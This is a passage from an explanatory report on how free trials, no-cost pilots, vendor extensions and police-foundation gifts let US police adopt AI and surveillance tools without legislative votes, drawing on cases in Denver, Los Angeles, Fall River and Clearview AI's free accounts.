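# How outside funding lets government agencies adopt AI without legislative scrutiny

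## How do legislatures normally control what agencies buy?

In most democracies, a government agency may spend public money only with the permission of an elected legislature, such as a city council, state legislature or national parliament. Legislators oversee police forces, hospitals and welfare offices by voting on their yearly budgets and often on large contracts. But an agency can get an artificial intelligence (AI) system without either vote. A company may offer a free trial, a charity may buy software and give it to the police, a national ministry may pay with a grant, or another public body may share access to a system it already owns. These are all forms of *outside funding*, meaning money, equipment or software that an agency receives from a source other than its own legislature's budget.

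The best-documented cases come from US police departments, and the same few tools recur in them. *Automated license plate readers* (ALPRs) are cameras that log passing vehicles and check their plates against lists, such as lists of stolen cars. *Facial recognition* software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known faces. *Gunshot detection* systems pick up loud noises through microphones placed around a neighborhood and use software to identify gunfire. Police *drones* are small remote-controlled aircraft that stream video, and they involve AI only when software steers them or analyzes the footage. *Real-time crime centers* are police units that combine live cameras, plate readers and other data feeds on one software platform. Crump (2016), in *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement*, a law review article on three West Coast cities, explained that this combination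 is appealing because an officer who notices something suspicious on a camera can check, in the same program, which cars have just driven through the area.

### Three checks that people run together

The broadest check is the *appropriation*, a legislature's legal permission for an agency to spend a stated sum on a stated purpose. In Montana, a municipal official who spends more than the governing body appropriated is personally liable for the amount, according to MSU Local Government Center's *What are budgeting limitations* (2025). But appropriations usually cover broad categories. Most local governments in North Carolina prepare detailed budget documents, but the ordinance their boards adopt contains little beyond expected revenues, tax levies and totals for each department, function or project, according to Millonzi (2023), *Local Government Budgeting for Specific Expenditures, Projects,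 or Contracts*. Similarly, under the 2026 budget of the City of Burleson, Texas, the council controls each department's total in the main operating funds, and staff can shift money below that level by administrative procedure. So a council (the elected legislature of a city or county, whatever its local name) that passes the police budget has normally approved a sum for policing, not a list of products. A police chief who wants a new software subscription can often pay for it with money the council approved months earlier.

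A council's vote on a particular contract is separate from its decision to appropriate money, and many cities require that vote only for contracts at or above a set price, the *approval threshold*. In Sacramento, the council must authorize contracts of $250,000 or more, under the city code's section on the *Award of contracts by city council*. The city manager then signs the contract, which certifies that enough appropriated money remains to pay for it. A contract can pass either check without the other; for example, the money can be available even if the council never sees the contract. In Auburn, Washington, approval through the budget can replace a separate council vote. Under the City of Auburn's *Contract authorization limits*, a contract listed individually in the annual budget needs only the mayor's signature, while unbudgeted spending above $100,000 goes to the council. Denver's council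 also votes on only certain contracts, as an executive order of the City of Denver (2025) sets out, and the cutoff there has been disputed.

*Procurement* is the set of rules and steps by which a government buys goods and services, including bidding, contract review and signature. Staff run this process, not legislators. According to Millonzi's July 2026 guide, *When May a Local Government, Public Authority, or Local School Administrative Unit*, before anyone in a North Carolina local government places an order, a finance officer has to determine that an appropriation authorizes the purchase and that enough of the money is left. This step doesn't require anyone to consider whether the product is a good idea.

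All three checks depend on the agency making a payment. If it pays nothing, there is no appropriation for the legislature to approve and no price to compare with a threshold. In many places, the procurement office also has no purchase to review.

### How price came to stand for risk

Most governments sort purchases by dollar value. For smaller, informal purchases, staff may need only a few price quotes or a government credit card, while larger, formal ones require sealed bids and sometimes a council vote (Duchicela, Jaffe and colleagues, 2023). *Are Procurement Thresholds Slowing You Down*, their guide from Harvard's Government Performance Lab, compares the dollar limits in nine cities, using city documents, a few of them more than a decade old.

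| City | Population (2020) | Informal purchase below | Council review above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Fe | 88,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Kirkland | 92,000 | $7,500 | $50,000 |
| Asheville | 95,000 | $5,000 | $90,000 |
| Ann Arbor | 123,000 | $3,000 | $75,000 |
| Atlanta | 499,000 | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Washington, DC | 690,000 | $5,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Jacksonville | 950,000 | $4,500 | not applicable |
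| San Diego | 1,385,000 | $25,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Houston | 2,305,000 | $3,000 | $50,000 |

On these figures, a $60,000 surveillance system would go to the council in Houston, but in San Diego the rule on contract value would not send it to the council until it cost about $3 million.

Governments sort purchases this way mostly to limit paperwork. In 1982 President Reagan ordered federal agencies to simplify procurement and cut its administrative cost, particularly for "small" purchases of $25,000 or less, and the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards* traces the federal purchase card to that order. Cities also weigh paperwork against oversight. Ann Arbor's voters agreed in 2021 to raise the council's threshold from $25,000, set in 1995, to $75,000. Duchicela and colleagues reported that the change cut the number of purchases needing a council vote by 40 percent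 but affected only 4 percent of the total value of city contracts. Charleston, South Carolina, raised its limit from $40,000 to $100,000 after finding that 47 of the 143 procurement items its council had handled over eleven months would not have gone to the council under the higher limit. Some thresholds may rise further. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) wants the state's small-purchase threshold raised, and the City of Menlo Park's *Award authority and bid requirements* sets the California city manager's signing limit at $100,000 from July 2026 and adjusts it automatically each year, but never downward.

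Basing legislative review on price makes sense for most of what a city buys. Purchasing rules guard against overpayment, favoritism toward certain firms and spending money the city does not have, all of which get worse as the price goes up. A council therefore loses very little when it stops voting on office furniture. But the harm from a tool that records where people drive or whose face appears on a camera depends on whom it watches, how long the data are kept and who else can see them, which have little to do with the tool's price.

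### Cards, consent agendas and borrowed contracts

Below the thresholds, agencies usually buy with a *purchasing card*, a credit card that a government issues to its employees for small and frequent purchases. GFOA's *Using Purchasing Cards to Streamline the Purchasing Process*, guidance from an association of government finance officers, recommends such cards, with controls, because they reduce the number of purchase orders and invoices. Millonzi warned that a card purchase can commit a government before its finance office has reviewed it. North Carolina law requires the review to come first, but a finance officer can comply by setting aside, say, $5,000 for a parks department's card purchases over a month, and may never consider the individual products.

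Even a contract that reaches the council may get very little attention. Many councils use a *consent agenda*, a set of routine items that members approve in a single vote, generally without debate. MRSC's *Understanding the Consent Agenda in Local Government Meetings*, written for local governments in Washington State, lists routine contracts and budget amendments among the usual contents. Any member can ask to discuss an item separately, but someone has to notice it first, and MRSC names vague descriptions and overlong lists among the common mistakes.

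Ordinary oversight can be thin even when every formal step takes place. In July 2010, city staff in Oakland, California, asked the council for permission to accept $2.9 million in federal money for a center that would combine the city's and the port's surveillance feeds. Crump found that the committee stage took less than two minutes, with no questions, and that the item then went to the full council as one of sixty-five on the consent calendar. She did not think staff had hidden anything. They came early and described the project, but neither the council nor the public grasped what it meant. Any comparison with outside funding should therefore start from how oversight works in practice, not from an ideal.

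The last shortcut is *piggybacking*, which means buying under a contract that another government has already put out to bid. MRSC's *Intergovernmental Procurement and 'Piggybacking'* explains that in Washington State the host can be a public agency anywhere in the United States, provided that the two governments sign an agreement and the vendor accepted such use in the original solicitation. The buyer saves time and may get a better price, but it has to accept more or less what the host negotiated. MRSC's cautious advice is to take the product as bid and change only immaterial things such as paint color, though terms can vary within limits. This hardly matters for a fire truck, but a city buying a license-plate-reader network might want to change the terms about data.

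### What happens when the purchase is AI

The most direct evidence on how these controls work for AI purchases comes from *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2023 and June 2024, the researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for 60 to 90 minutes each, and read the cities' procurement handbooks and AI policies where they could get them. Most interviewees worked in information technology (IT) or innovation departments. The researchers asked them to describe an AI purchase from start to finish, and defined AI broadly enough to include license plate readers and gunshot detection.

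Interviewees described a full procurement process that involves many people. The city publishes a request for proposals, and vendors respond. In one city, ten employees scored each vendor on several criteria, then met to choose three for a live demonstration. The city and the winner then negotiate a contract, which may cover matters such as who pays if someone sues over bias. But much of the AI in these cities never went through this process. Free services such as ChatGPT, cheap subscriptions, and tools donated by universities, foundations or companies fell under the cost thresholds, and in many cities they skipped the procurement department altogether. The city accepted the vendor's terms of use without bidding or negotiation. Cities often accepted existing terms in piggyback purchases too, because nobody reopened the contract.

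One procurement director described cost thresholds as a way to "triage risk" by dollar value. In another interview, an IT director said that below a certain five-figure sum, their city had few means "to control, or even have visibility of what departments do", and its police department could buy technology without consulting IT. The director recalled an employee who had used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor.

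One city sent anything involving a company or vendor through central review, including in-kind gifts, reasoning that a donation still comes with a contract and a scope of work. Whether a gift counts as procurement depends on the definition. Johnson and colleagues noted that New York City's definition covers obtaining goods and services whether or not money changes hands, while the federal definition assumes a payment.

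Findings from seven cities may not generalize. The researchers recruited interviewees through professional contacts and the introductions those contacts made (snowball sampling), and the sample leans toward big cities. Ten of the 19 interviewees worked in cities of more than 500,000 people and only three in cities of fewer than 200,000, the size range of most US local governments. None of the listed interviewees worked in a police department, and the study left out vendors and residents. The paper's conclusion that AI is "most often" acquired outside formal solicitation rests on what employees recalled, not on a count of purchases, and their knowledge was incomplete. One said the city had never bought any AI, while colleagues said it had. The paper's account of how cities acquire AI outside formal solicitation seems solid, but how often they do so is uncertain.

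In *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) talked to officials about the new rules for buying AI and found some support for the mechanism. They observed that pilots are small by definition, so their value can easily fall below the threshold for review. They also found that some agencies did not know the AI rules applied to them.

### Four degrees of lost oversight

An agency *bypasses* its legislature when it adopts a tool without a legislative vote, or with a vote that could not determine whether and how the agency would use it. Bypasses vary widely in how much control the legislature loses, and Crump's cases illustrate four degrees of loss.

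The simplest way for a legislature to control what an agency buys is to vote against funding it. In 2008, Seattle's council barred the use of certain funds for surveillance cameras in parks. But the police department found other money and switched on three cameras in Cal Anderson Park without informing the council.

When legislators vote on the money but not the tool, they approve a sum and learn later what it bought. Seattle's council, for example, authorized the police chief to accept about $3.6 million in federal funds to train first responders for terrorist attacks, in an ordinance that did not mention drones. The department spent about $82,500 of the grant on a drone in 2010, and council members found out from the news in 2012.

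*A vote after deployment* comes when the tool is already running. This happened with the Cal Anderson cameras. The council later agreed to a trial of cameras in three more parks and, when the city auditor found no evidence that the cameras had reduced crime, ordered them removed. A late vote can still end a tool's use, but it puts the burden on whoever wants the tool gone, and it cannot undo recording that has already happened.

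Finally, legislators may get *a vote when the terms are already fixed*, in which they can say yes or no but can change little. Oakland came close to this in July 2013, when staff returned for a second round of federal money and the surveillance center had become controversial. Council member Libby Schaaf warned that "if we do not approve this money tonight, we jeopardize losing valuable resources". The council approved the money, but it could still restrict the center to data sources that the city and port owned and tell staff to write a privacy policy. A council voting on a piggyback contract can change less, because another government has already chosen the product and settled most of the conditions.

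## How do free trials and no-cost pilots avoid a vote?

A *no-cost pilot* is a time-limited deployment for which the vendor charges the agency nothing. Because there is no payment to approve or to measure against a threshold, a police department can usually start one without asking its council. Once the vendor installs the tool, officers use it for a few months while the department counts the arrests, recovered cars or quicker responses that it credits to the tool. When the free period ends, the department cites those numbers to ask for a paid contract. It is harder for the council to refuse at that point, because it would be taking away a tool officers use every day rather than turning down one they have never had.

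Orlando's police department reached the last of these steps in early 2026, when it sought 11 drones from Skydio, a California manufacturer, to fly from nine docking stations around the city. DroneXL (2026), a news site that covers the drone industry, reported that data from the department's own trial had made the vote straightforward. A trial can also save a city from a bad purchase, and some police departments have dropped a tool after trying it for free. But the people who run the trial, choose what to count and report the results often want the tool themselves.

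### Denver's license plate readers

Denver's dispute over license plate readers lasted about two years and involved most of the ways around a price threshold. GovTech's *Denver Mayor Extends City's Use of Flock License Plate Readers* reports that Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that sells the readers to police, installed 111 cameras at 70 intersections in the city in 2024 for an eight-month pilot. Police get an alert within about 15 seconds when a camera detects a listed plate.

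In Denver, contracts worth more than $500,000 need the council's approval. The table compares the deals that followed the pilot with that threshold.

| Date | Deal | Price | Council vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Two more years of Flock | $666,000 | Rejected, 12–0 |
| Summer 2025 | Flock until October | Just under $500,000 | None |
| October 2025 | Flock for five more months | $0 | None |
| March 31, 2026 | One year of Axon, 50 cameras | $150,000 | Approved, 7–6 |

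In its first vote, Denver's city council refused to pay for two more years of license plate readers, but the cameras stayed on. Residents and council members feared that other police forces would use the data, including some that work closely with federal immigration authorities. On the day of the vote, Mayor Mike Johnston's administration withdrew its support for its own proposal and asked the council to reject it. Axios' *Denver's controversial license plate reader extension rejected* also reported that the mayor's office planned to keep the pilot going while a task force gathered public feedback.

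Over the summer the administration signed a new contract priced just below the threshold. In October 2025, when that contract was about to run out, Johnston announced the five-month extension at no cost. At the May proposal's rate of $3,000 per camera per year, the five free months were worth about $139,000. If Flock had billed for them under the summer contract, the contract would have passed $500,000 and gone to the council.

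Johnston's main reason for extending the contract was crime. His office called the cameras a "game changer" and credited them with 352 arrests and 250 recovered vehicles. Colorado Politics' *Anger grows as Denver mayor extends Flock camera contract* (2025) reports that he also said the decision was his to make, because a task force gives feedback and doesn't take over the city's executive power. His spokesperson described the extension as "as much a trial period for Flock as it is for the city", though the cameras had already been up for well over a year. Close to 700 people came to a town hall that evening to demand that he turn them off.

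The mayor got concessions from Flock. The company would owe $100,000 each time it shared Denver's data with the federal government. Police could search the data only for certain crimes, and not in connection with immigration or reproductive health care. Outside police forces would have to sign an agreement before they could see the data, and the state attorney general could prosecute them if they broke it. Denver7 reported that more than 80 law enforcement agencies and four FBI agents in Colorado had previously had access. Councilman Kevin Flynn said the new terms satisfied him. Other council members objected that they had learned of the deal from the news.

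Denver's five-month extension with Flock still lacked a key signature in late January, three months after it began, although Flock had agreed to the terms verbally, according to Hoodline's *Denver’s License-Plate Spy Cameras Keep Rolling Without A Signed Deal* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of other outlets' reporting. If that is right, the safeguards that the mayor offered in place of a vote may have been hard to enforce for much of the extension.

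Council members had no vote to cast, so nine of the 13 asked Denver's auditor, Tim O'Brien, who countersigns city contracts, not to sign. CBS News' *Denver City Council seeks to block Flock cameras contract* reported the request. O'Brien said he would consider whether the administration had "intentionally split" the contract. Denver's contracting rules forbid splitting, which means dividing one purchase into pieces so that each falls below a threshold. A spokesperson for the mayor said a no-cost extension was within the mayor's authority.

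In February 2026 O'Brien refused to sign, citing the city's legal liability if people's personal information got out. He told reporters that 80 percent of those with access to the Flock data were outside Denver's public safety department, which is hard to reconcile with the mayor's claim that the new deal had closed the system to outsiders. The refusal didn't shut the system down. According to CBS News' *Denver auditor refuses to sign city's current contract with Flock Group*, the mayor's office maintained that the contract had taken effect when Johnston signed it and that the auditor's job was to check approvals, paperwork and whether there was enough money in the budget. O'Brien interpreted the city charter differently. Under the mayor's interpretation, an auditor has almost nothing to check in a free contract, because it needs no money from the budget.

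Days later Johnston dropped Flock and chose Axon, the Arizona company that makes Tasers and body cameras. Colorado Politics' *Denver ends contract with license plate camera vendor Flock* (2026) noted that in December the council had approved a five-year, $27 million contract with Axon for body cameras and Tasers. The plate data would go onto the platform that already held the city's body camera footage. The new contract covered 50 cameras for one year at $150,000. The rate was again $3,000 per camera per year, so the total stayed far below the threshold only because the deal was smaller and shorter.

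News outlets disagreed about whether the Denver City Council had to approve the contract to replace Flock. Colorado Politics reported that, according to the mayor's office, the contract would need council approval. But Axios' *Denver City Council considers Flock's replacement* reported that the contract was under the $500,000 threshold, and a spokesperson said Mayor Johnston sought a vote because he had told the council in October that he would bring it a long-term agreement. Axios' account fits the price rule better. It implies that Johnston sought the vote because of a political promise and, on price alone, could have signed the contract without one.

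The council approved the contract 7–6 on March 31, 2026, the day the Flock contract ended. Members had received the text on March 13, five days before the committee vote, and the surveillance task force did not see it until March 19, according to an ACLU statement cited in Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon*. The deal was still better than the one the council had rejected in 2025, with fewer than half as many cameras, data kept for 21 days instead of 30, and no automatic sharing with other agencies. Councilwoman Sarah Parady, who voted no, worried that without an ordinance the police and the mayor would decide on any expansion. Flynn thought a contract could contain stronger controls than an ordinance.

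The months without a vote helped the city's case for the cameras. By February 2026 the city was citing more than 400 recovered cars, over 60 seized firearms and the use of plate readers in 16 homicide investigations during 2025. Part of that record dates from after the council rejected the extension. Denver Gazette's *Denver mayor’s office requests delay on Axon ALPR contract vote* reports Johnston saying that the city hadn't wanted to lose access while it looked for another vendor, and that the free extension "bought ourselves the time".

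The summer and October contracts bypassed the council, because the city adopted both without a vote after the council had turned down a longer one, but neither was secret. The October deal drew a town hall, a letter from most of the council and a public refusal by the auditor, and this pressure probably contributed to the stricter terms and the change of vendor. On December 1, 2026, The Denver Focal's *Denver Councilmembers Push Warrant Requirement for License Plate Surveillance Searches* (2026) reported that several members had proposed requiring police to get a warrant before searching plate data.

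### When a vendor keeps working unpaid

A vendor has good reason to leave its equipment running when a customer stops paying. In July 2025, Parady met Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, and her aide circulated notes of the conversation. According to *Denver Flock surveillance update* (Ives, 2025), Langley did not know when Denver had last paid the company, and said it would not remove the cameras over missed payments if it sensed the city still wanted them. The notes come from the office of one of Flock's strongest critics, but Flock did provide five free months soon afterward.

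Something similar had already happened in Fall River, Massachusetts, with ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system. The city announced the system in 2012, at $90,000 for the first year and $120,000 a year after that. WBSM, a local radio station, reported that the district attorney was putting in $50,000 from his forfeiture account. In July 2017 the police chief, Al Dupere, told the company he planned to stop using the system because it raised too many false alarms and missed real gunfire. ShotSpotter kept it running for free, promised to improve it and offered to help the city find grants. By December, Dupere said he was pleased with the response.

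The free service lasted until spring 2018. That February the system had missed all seven shots in a downtown killing, and Dupere put its accuracy at about 50 percent, compared with the 90 percent the company had promised. The city left ShotSpotter out of its next budget, and the company switched the system off but left the sensors in place. GovTech's *After Too Many Shots Missed Fall River Mass Ends Deal with ShotSpotter* quoted the mayor as disappointed that the company was "walking away" instead of continuing to work on the product. He had been willing to keep the system for free but not for $120,000 a year.

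Fall River is the best evidence that free use doesn't always end in a purchase. The police compared the tool's performance with what had been promised, found that it fell short and said so publicly. The case also shows how much it matters whether a tool has a price. The system monitored the city's streets for about nine months even though the police chief had decided to drop it, and whether it was worth having became a pressing question only when it had to compete with officers, cameras and vehicles for money in the budget.

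In nearby New Bedford, ShotSpotter was still sending alerts, and police were still responding to them, more than a month after the city's contract ended on June 30, according to The New Bedford Light. The department had decided not to renew, but its spokesperson said the decision might not be final.

### Denver's drones

Denver's drone trials did not come up for a vote and got much less attention than its plate readers. Under a *drone as first responder* program, police send a drone to an emergency call, where it streams video to officers before they arrive. 9NEWS (2025) reported that the city signed a one-year pilot contract for such drones with Flock on August 11, 2025. The council had unanimously rejected an extension of Flock's camera contract three months earlier. Members of the surveillance task force said in October that they had only recently learned of the drone pilot.

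In mid-October, with the Flock drones not yet installed, the police began a separate trial with Skydio that cost the city nothing and ran until March 2026. Two drones based on the roof of police headquarters covered about two nautical miles in each direction. The department announced the trial in December. Council member Serena Gonzales-Gutierrez, who also sat on the task force, said she first heard of the program when Denver7 contacted her for *Denver police quietly launch drones as first-responders*.

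By that point the department had results to publish. The drones had gone to 215 calls and arrived first more than 80 percent of the time. On more than 30 percent of calls the pilots decided that no patrol car was needed, and they judged that they had given officers critical information on 95 percent of missions. The arrival figure is fairly objective, but the 95 percent figure is the pilots' opinion of their own work. There was no figure on how often the drones filmed people unconnected to the call, which was closer to what worried Gonzales-Gutierrez.

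The council did not vote on whether to test drones, which company to use or what rules should apply, and at least one member learned of the trial from a reporter. The police department set some limits itself, and it can also lift them. CBS News reported that the department was building a public dashboard of flights and would not use the plate reader on the Flock drones during the pilot.

Other cities have made similar arrangements. In June 2026 police in Fort Worth, Texas, were flying two drones backed by a team of ten, under a one-year partnership with Flock that cost the city nothing, according to GovTech's *Drone Program Gives Fort Worth Police ‘Eyes in the Sky’* (2026). A year is long for a trial, and it gives a police force time to train people, make the drones part of its routine and build a record of successes before anyone has to find the money.

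### A majority against, and the pilot goes ahead

In Los Angeles, a free pilot did come before the council, and it went ahead even though most of the members voted to stop it.

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) wanted to test 30 of Axon's plate-reading cameras for three months at no charge. The cameras would be mounted on streetlights in the west of the San Fernando Valley and draw power from them. The Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the department, approved the pilot on September 22, 2026. The board also approved a separate ten-year, $235 million contract with Axon that month, as MyNewsLA's *LA City Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026) reported, so Axon already had a large financial stake in the department.

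The council could review the board's decision, but only if it chose to. On October 6 it voted 10–4 to take jurisdiction over the pilot. Two weeks later its Public Safety Committee voted 3–2 to recommend a veto, according to MyNewsLA's *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program* (2026). On October 27 the full council voted 9–6 in favor of sending the pilot back to the commissioners, one vote short of the ten the motion needed. The headline on MyNewsLA's *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA* (2026) is a little misleading, because the council failed to block the pilot but never voted on a motion to approve it.

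Before the cameras went up, Councilman Hugo Soto-Martinez, who led the opposition, wanted an independent audit of how the LAPD and outside agencies had used plate data, board oversight of data sharing, and tighter limits on how many LAPD staff could use the system. He was not asking for a permanent ban. The department replied that it had already tightened its rules. Its chief information officer, Dean Gialamas, described the pilot as a more restrictive model that would "test, evaluate and report back before any longer-term decision is made". Councilman John Lee, who supported the pilot, asked the commissioners to audit its results and confirm that safeguards were in place before any expansion.

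Both sides wanted an audit, but they disagreed about whether it should come before or after the cameras. A free pilot tends to put the cameras first. That order has a reasonable argument behind it, since a three-month test of 30 cameras is small and an audit of real use can find things that an audit of plans can't. But the pilot's terms may outlast it. Gialamas told the council that the Axon contract would be the template for all of the department's plate reader vendors.

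The voting rule decided the outcome in Los Angeles. If the pilot had needed the council's approval, nine of the 15 members could have defeated it. But the commissioners had already approved it, and it would go ahead unless the council overrode them, so six members were enough to save it. Minneapolis had the opposite default. In July 2026 its council split 6–6 on a free 75-day trial of Skydio drones, which police would have flown to 911 calls from a fire station in the north of the city. sUAS News' *‘Eyes in the sky’* (2026) reported that residents had submitted 165 pages of written testimony against the plan. The proposal needed a majority in favor, so the tie defeated it.

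In early October, before any cameras had gone up, Bob Blumenfield, whose district was to get them, urged colleagues not to slow down the Los Angeles pilot. He said it had been "in the works for a very long time" and argued that the people behind it had already spent time and money. A product that is free to the city can still take months of staff work, and that work becomes a reason to continue.

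Under the definition used here, the Los Angeles pilot was not a bypass, because the council held a vote that could have stopped it. Opponents lost in public, under a rule that favored the pilot's supporters.

### Free accounts for individual officers

All of these pilots involved a department's leadership, but Clearview AI, a facial recognition company based in New York, went around the leadership too. Between summer 2019 and February 2020, it offered free trials to almost anyone with a government or police email address. Most trials allowed 30 days of unlimited searches of a database of more than three billion images, which the company had copied from social media and other websites without permission. It told police in Lakeland, Florida, that its software "only takes one minute to install".

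The scale of Clearview's use by public agencies is known mainly because a source leaked usage data to BuzzFeed News, whose reporters then contacted every public agency in it. In 2021 they reported that people at 1,803 publicly funded agencies had run almost 340,000 searches by February 2020. Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed the data's authenticity. Of the agencies, 337 confirmed that employees had tested or used the software, 210 denied it and 1,159 did not answer that question. The true number is probably much higher than 337, since 69 agencies first denied any use and later found that employees had used it.

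BuzzFeed News compared the approach to the way workplace software such as Slack and Dropbox spreads. Individual employees get a free account, like the product and press their employer to buy it. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement ran more than 8,000 searches and later signed a $224,000 contract, but many police forces tried the software and decided against it. In Leawood, Kansas, two officers ran 50 searches before their department declined to buy it.

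The agencies' own inquiries showed how little control they had over employees' use of Clearview. Officials at 34 public bodies said they had found employees using it without approval. A captain in Chula Vista, California, insisted that officers could not sign up on their own, then discovered that some had. In Los Angeles, more than 25 officers and investigators ran nearly 475 searches, which a deputy chief called "not authorized". The department banned commercial facial recognition in November 2020 after the reporters' inquiry. In Tacoma, Washington, one officer ran nearly 800 searches during a year-long trial.

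Alameda, California, is the case that matters most for legislative control because its council had already voted to ban facial recognition, in December 2019. In summer 2019, an officer there had warned a Clearview cofounder that a paid contract would be "an uphill battle". Alameda police appear to have kept using Clearview's free version despite the ban until at least February 2020, without city officials' knowledge. Free trials don't leave invoices as a paid subscription would, and council members and the city manager said the trials made the use hard to track.

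These trials were full bypasses and went further than Denver's drones, because in many places neither the council nor the police chief knew there was anything to decide. After March 2020, Clearview changed its rules to require a superior's approval and an administrator to monitor use. The new rules put the department back in control but don't give the council a say.

### New features under an old contract

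A vendor can also add AI to a product that an agency already has. If the addition is free, the contract price doesn't change, so it doesn't trigger a price-based rule for requiring a vote. A body camera or plate reader subscription that a council approved years ago may now do much more. This route is less well documented than free trials, and it is unclear how common it is.

The closest example concerns data sharing. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (March 2026) points to Mountain View, California, where Flock had turned on sharing settings under the city's existing contract. This let other agencies search recordings from the same cameras without a new purchase, even though who can search the data is one of the things a council would most want to decide.

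Some of the equipment in these pilots already has abilities that the police say they won't use. Denver's Flock drones can read license plates. The Axon cameras that replaced Flock's on Denver's streets can stream live video, which worried at least one council member. In Los Angeles, Ubicquia, the subcontractor hired to install the streetlight cameras, advertises AI that can identify pedestrians, vehicles and other objects, though the police told the council that their system would do no "person-focused analytics". For now, contracts and department policies set these limits. A department could later lift one without spending anything, so a rule that sends contracts to the council based on price would not require it to ask the council first.

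## How do private gifts bring AI into police departments?

A gift can keep a tool in use for years after a free trial would have ended. Gifts to American police often come through a *police foundation*, a private charity that raises money for a police department. The first in the country started in New York in 1971. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, investigated these charities in about 2014 and found them in dozens of places. At the time, the foundations in New York and Los Angeles were each giving their departments about $3 million a year. Many of the gifts were uncontroversial. For example, the Los Angeles foundation had spent much of its first $20 million on things like bicycles and police dogs.

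A technology gift usually begins with a request from the police. In Los Angeles, the chief's office told the foundation which product it wanted and which vendor should supply it, according to Cecilia Glassman, who ran the foundation at the time. The foundation found the money, bought the product and gave it to the department. Because a charity does the buying, the purchase falls outside the city's procurement rules. The city doesn't need to appropriate money, ask for bids or negotiate a price, and officials only have to decide whether to accept the gift.

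Police leaders like the speed of private gifts. Steve Soboroff, then president of the Los Angeles police commission, told ProPublica that the LAPD had very little discretionary money and that asking the foundation for a grant avoided nearly all of the "red tape". His complaint is fair, since a police budget can be very large and still leave the chief little to spend freely.

A gift can also create demand for more of the same. In the late 1970s, when New York City was short of money, its police foundation paid for bulletproof vests and distributed them by raffle. A former officer said this persuaded the administration that officers needed vests. That was a good outcome, but a gift can also create demand for a surveillance tool that a council might not have chosen.

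### The Palantir gift in Los Angeles

In 2007 the LAPD wanted software from Palantir, a startup that had received money from the CIA's venture capital arm. Palantir had designed the software for spy agencies, and it let users track individuals by connecting crime reports with data from surveillance cameras and license plate readers. The department had a multibillion-dollar budget and could have bought the software itself, but ProPublica reported that this would have meant about a year of public meetings, a council vote and possibly competitive bidding.

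Instead, Police Chief William Bratton turned to the foundation, which asked the retail chain Target for money in November 2007. Target gave $200,000, according to Glassman, and the foundation bought the software and donated it to the police. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes much police surveillance, puts Target's contribution at $178,000 and says the police used Palantir's services for *predictive policing*, the use of data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved.

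Either sum is far above $10,000, the value at which Los Angeles requires the council to approve a gift to the police, but ProPublica found no indication in city records that the council ever voted on this one. The elected council would have had to approve a purchase, yet it apparently had no say in the gift, although the chief, the foundation and Target all knew about the software. A missing record doesn't prove that there was no vote, but if there wasn't one, the gift bypassed the council entirely and broke an existing city rule.

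Unlike some of the free trials, the gift did not quickly lead to a public reckoning. Palantir later won contracts worth millions of dollars from the Los Angeles and New York police in the three years before ProPublica's report. It is unclear how much the gift contributed to those sales. But the Los Angeles police had received the software years earlier without having to justify its cost to the council, which must have made Palantir easier to choose.

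### Donors that are also vendors

Unlike Target, many donors sell police software. Palantir gave the Los Angeles foundation $10,000 in 2013 to sponsor its annual awards ceremony, and made gifts of similar size to the New York foundation. IBM gave the New York foundation between $10,000 and $25,000. IBM's software ran the New York police's citywide surveillance hub, which the foundation had helped pay for. A company can therefore give money to a charity that buys the kind of equipment the company sells, for a department that is already its customer.

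Sometimes a company donates its own product. In December 2013, Taser International (now Axon) gave the LAPD 50 stun guns worth more than $48,000. The guns were an experimental model that officers were testing for the company. The police commission approved the gift in less than five seconds, according to ProPublica, which timed the video. The council's Public Safety Committee and the full council then approved it without debate. The city held every vote its rules required, but nobody used them to ask what the company was getting out of the test.

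Showing that donations win contracts is harder. When Motorola and Raytheon competed for a $600 million emergency radio system for the Los Angeles region, Motorola gave the police foundation more than $164,000 through a foundation that its executives controlled, and Raytheon gave it equipment worth $311,000. Motorola won although Raytheon had given more, so the size of the gifts cannot explain the result. Motorola had also appointed Bratton, by then a former police chief, to a board seat that paid $240,000 a year.

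Bernard Parks, who founded the Los Angeles foundation as police chief and later sat on the city council, thought such gifts tainted contracting. The foundation was supposed to avoid donations from companies bidding for police work, he said, but no rule stopped it from taking them. Soboroff disagreed. He thought donors had "an insatiable appetite to help" and was not concerned about their motives. Los Angeles requires police staff to sign a statement that they have looked into possible conflicts of interest. In New York, the city comptroller and the conflicts of interest board both told ProPublica that they did not track the foundation's gifts to the police.

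Parks still supported police foundations but wanted closer oversight of them. He worried that officials might one day ask, "when did we buy 50 drones?"

### Whether foundations must open their records

If a police department buys a camera system, anyone can request the contract under public records law. A police foundation is legally a private charity, so it mainly has to meet the reporting rules in the tax code, which require far less detail. New York's foundation published the names of donors who gave $1,000 or more, grouped by size of gift, but did not say what its grants paid for. The police department's budget put all the grants under a single line for "non-city funds". The Los Angeles foundation's filings were more specific, listing $460,000 spent on surveillance cameras and license plate readers in 2011, and almost $25,000 in 2012 to upgrade "Stingrays", devices that collect data from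 nearby cellphones.

A court case in Atlanta has tested whether a police foundation can keep its records private. The Atlanta Police Foundation paid for many of the city's surveillance cameras and for the center where officers watch the live video. It also backed a large police training complex that opponents call "Cop City". Police foundations argue that they don't have to answer records requests because they are not public entities. EFF reported in 2025 that a judge had ordered the Atlanta foundation to release documents about the training complex.

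The ruling weakens the claim that a foundation's private status always protects its files. But it concerned documents about the training complex, not the camera network, and a Georgia court's order does not bind courts in California or New York. Someone who wants to know how another city's foundation chose a vendor may have to sue separately.

A council vote can reveal the same information with much less effort, because the police must submit paperwork beforehand. The most detailed account of how a recent gift came about is in a Los Angeles council file.

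### Donated plate readers and drones in Los Angeles

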